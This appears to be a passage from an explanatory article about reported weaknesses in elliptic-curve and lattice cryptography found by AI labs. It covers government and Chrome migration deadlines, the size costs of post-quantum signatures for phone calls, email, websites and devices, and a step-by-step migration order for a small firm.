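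Doubling the key size would restore HAWK's strength but remove its main advantage, its small size. Matthew Green, writing on the blog Cryptography Engineering, found it especially worrying that the attack on HAWK only combined known techniques. Public-key cryptography depends on a handful of hard problems, and Green argues that too few people have studied them to rule out better attacks.

On November 30, Anthropic published results that concern ML-DSA, the lattice-based algorithm that is the main replacement for today's signatures. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the new attack needs a large quantum computer and far more work than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical. The group, whose cryptographers had seen the results two weeks earlier, expects improvements to the attack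 but doesn't know whether they will ever threaten ML-DSA. It still recommends moving to ML-DSA, because a quantum computer would break today's algorithms with much less effort.

Two days later, three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies did not consider the discoveries an immediate and widespread threat. One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

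On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They said the weaknesses lie in the mathematics, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses are unrelated to the November lattice results. The companies didn't publish the methods or name the algorithm, but they moved the deadline for replacing the cryptography in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

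### Which algorithm it might be

The NSA's advisory tells operators to look for several kinds of algorithm, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concludes that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", partly because the agency didn't list RSA. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out that the agency's older guidance already specified P-384 and long RSA keys, so it would probably have written the same list without a new attack. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) adds that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each type, so an algorithm it hasn't approved isn't necessarily weak.

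Hurst's objection makes the list weak evidence, but there is other evidence. *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken, which to cryptographers means weaker than designed. The New York Times then reported on December 7 that AI models had found a major weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) says that Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October and that OpenAI reproduced it in November. These reports rely on unnamed sources, but together they make elliptic curves the most likely answer.

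Nobody has published the cost of an attack, which matters as much as the algorithm's name. If a new method cut the work of breaking a P-256 key to 2⁶⁴ steps, and a chip that takes a billion steps a second rented for $2 an hour, breaking one key would cost about $10 million. No thief would pay that to send Halden's customers a fake invoice, but an intelligence service might pay it for a certificate authority's key.

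Google is starting with P-256 keys. From March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificates issued under an authority that uses them, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). Visitors to a site with such a certificate will see a full-page warning. Google hasn't explained why it singled out P-256, and Martin notes that it may be following the NSA's guidance.

| Deadline | What has to happen |
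|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | New purchases for American national security systems must use post-quantum algorithms |
| March 15, 2027 | Chrome stops trusting P-256 certificate authorities |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI finish replacing the cryptography in their own systems |
| 2029 | Google finishes its own transition |
| 2031 | The most important American government systems use post-quantum signatures |
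| 2035 | American agencies finish the whole transition |

The two government dates come from *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) instead gives 2030 for the whole transition. NIST will also discourage RSA and elliptic curves of every approved length after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026).

### The price of the replacements

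Post-quantum signatures are quick enough to compute, but they take up much more space.

| Algorithm | Public key | Signature | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | In use |
| P-384 | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | Accepted by the NSA as a stopgap |
| RSA, 2,048 bits | about 256 bytes | 256 bytes | In use |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | NIST standard since 2024 |
| FN-DSA-512 | 897 bytes | 666 bytes | NIST has not finished the standard |
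| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | NIST standard since 2024 |

ML-DSA and FN-DSA both depend on lattice problems being hard to solve. SLH-DSA depends only on the hash functions that nearly all signatures already use, so better attacks on lattice problems wouldn't weaken it. Its signatures are large and slow, which makes it better suited to root keys, which are rarely used to sign, than to phone calls.

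#### Calls

The header that carries a call's signature is about 500 characters long today, and the signature takes up only 86 of them. An ML-DSA-44 signature would take 3,227 characters, making the header about 3,600 characters long. Phone companies often send call setup messages over UDP, a simple protocol suited to short messages. The SIP standard requires a congestion-controlled protocol such as TCP for messages over about 1,300 bytes when the sender doesn't know the largest packet the route can carry. Older equipment that can't switch to TCP may drop the header or the whole call, so longer signatures could increase the number of calls that arrive unsigned.

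P-384 would add only 42 characters. It is the obvious stopgap for calls if only 256-bit curves are affected, but the call-signing specifications are written around P-256 and would need to change first.

#### Email

Longer signatures barely matter in email, which may already carry megabytes of attachments, but longer public keys are a problem because senders publish them in DNS. DNS servers commonly keep replies under about 1,232 bytes and require a retry over a slower connection for longer ones. Some firewalls block the retry. An RSA key takes up about 400 characters, and an ML-DSA-44 key would take about 1,750. An FN-DSA key would take about 1,200, which just exceeds the limit once the rest of the reply is added. Senders could instead publish a fingerprint of the key and put the key in the message, but that would require a new standard.

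Email can probably wait longer than calls, since the NSA still accepts RSA as a stopgap. But a firm that signs with a 1,024-bit RSA key should replace it now.

#### Websites

Opening a secure web page typically involves five signatures and two public keys. Together they take up less than 500 bytes with P-256 and almost 15,000 with ML-DSA-44. Google and most other browser makers plan to avoid this increase by using Merkle Tree Certificates. An authority puts a large batch of certificates into a hash tree, like the one in a messaging app's key log, and signs only the tree head. Browsers download the signed heads in advance. A site then sends a short list of fingerprints, about 640 bytes for a batch of a million, to prove that its certificate is in the tree.

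#### Cheap devices

Computing an ML-DSA signature takes several kilobytes of working memory, a lot for a smart card or a $30 hardware key. The makers of many hardware keys block firmware changes, so owners will have to buy new keys to switch algorithms. The builder's firm will have to spend another $180 on six keys. Phones can get new algorithms in a software update, but some have security chips that can't store the new kind of key. Those phones would have to keep their passkeys in ordinary memory, where malware can copy them more easily.

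### An order for the migration

Every organization has to go through roughly the same steps, and each one stalls for a different reason.

1. **Take an inventory.** The NSA's advisory is a six-step list that begins here, as R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes. Halden's IT manager can list the laptops' certificates in an afternoon but can't see which algorithms the mail host, phone company and payroll service use. The manager has to ask, and small customers may wait a long time for an answer.

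2. **Support two algorithms.** Halden can't switch on a day when all its correspondents are ready, so it has to use the old and new algorithms side by side. Email allows this already, because a message can carry several DKIM signatures and the recipient's provider uses whichever it understands. But accepting either signature gives no extra protection, since a forger only has to break the weaker one. Requiring both does protect against a flaw in one of them, and the review group encourages hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematics. It works only where both sides already have the new software.

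3. **Create new roots of trust.** A new root key has to reach every device that will rely on it, which takes years for machines that rarely get updates. Chrome's deadline allows little more than three months, but authorities can use P-384 or RSA roots that browsers already trust. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, estimates that one in four unexpired web certificates comes from an affected authority. Nearly all will expire before March 15, so most site owners will get a suitable certificate at their next renewal without noticing. Call signing needs far fewer new roots, with 11 certification authorities at the last count.

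4. **Enroll everyone again.** Halden's laptops can request new certificates automatically, but nobody can convert an existing passkey to another algorithm. Each user has to create a new one, and about 5 billion passkeys are in use. Criminals already call employees and pretend to help them set up passkeys, and a worldwide campaign telling people to renew theirs would give those callers a better story. Sites can avoid this by offering the new passkey only after a successful login with the old one, and by never phoning or emailing anyone about it.

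5. **Switch off the old algorithm.** The protection arrives only at this point. Valsorda warns that authentication isn't secure while a system still trusts any vulnerable key, because a forger will simply use that one. Companies delay this step because it breaks whatever they missed in the inventory, such as a factory terminal from 2014.

Post-quantum signature standards are further along for some uses than for others. NIST has finished the standards for two algorithms, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force finished the formats for using ML-DSA in certificates and S/MIME email, but Merkle Tree Certificates are still a draft. Passkeys need no redesign, because a site already sends the browser a list of the algorithms it accepts, but browsers, phones and hardware keys still have to support the new algorithms. There seems to be no finished post-quantum standard for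 DKIM or for call signing.

Halden can carry out the last step for email itself by deleting the old DKIM key from its DNS records, and forged mail signed with that key will stop passing within a day or so. Northline, Halden's phone company, can't do the same for calls. If a forger works out Northline's old key, fake signatures will keep passing at every other phone company until the certificate expires or those companies stop accepting P-256.
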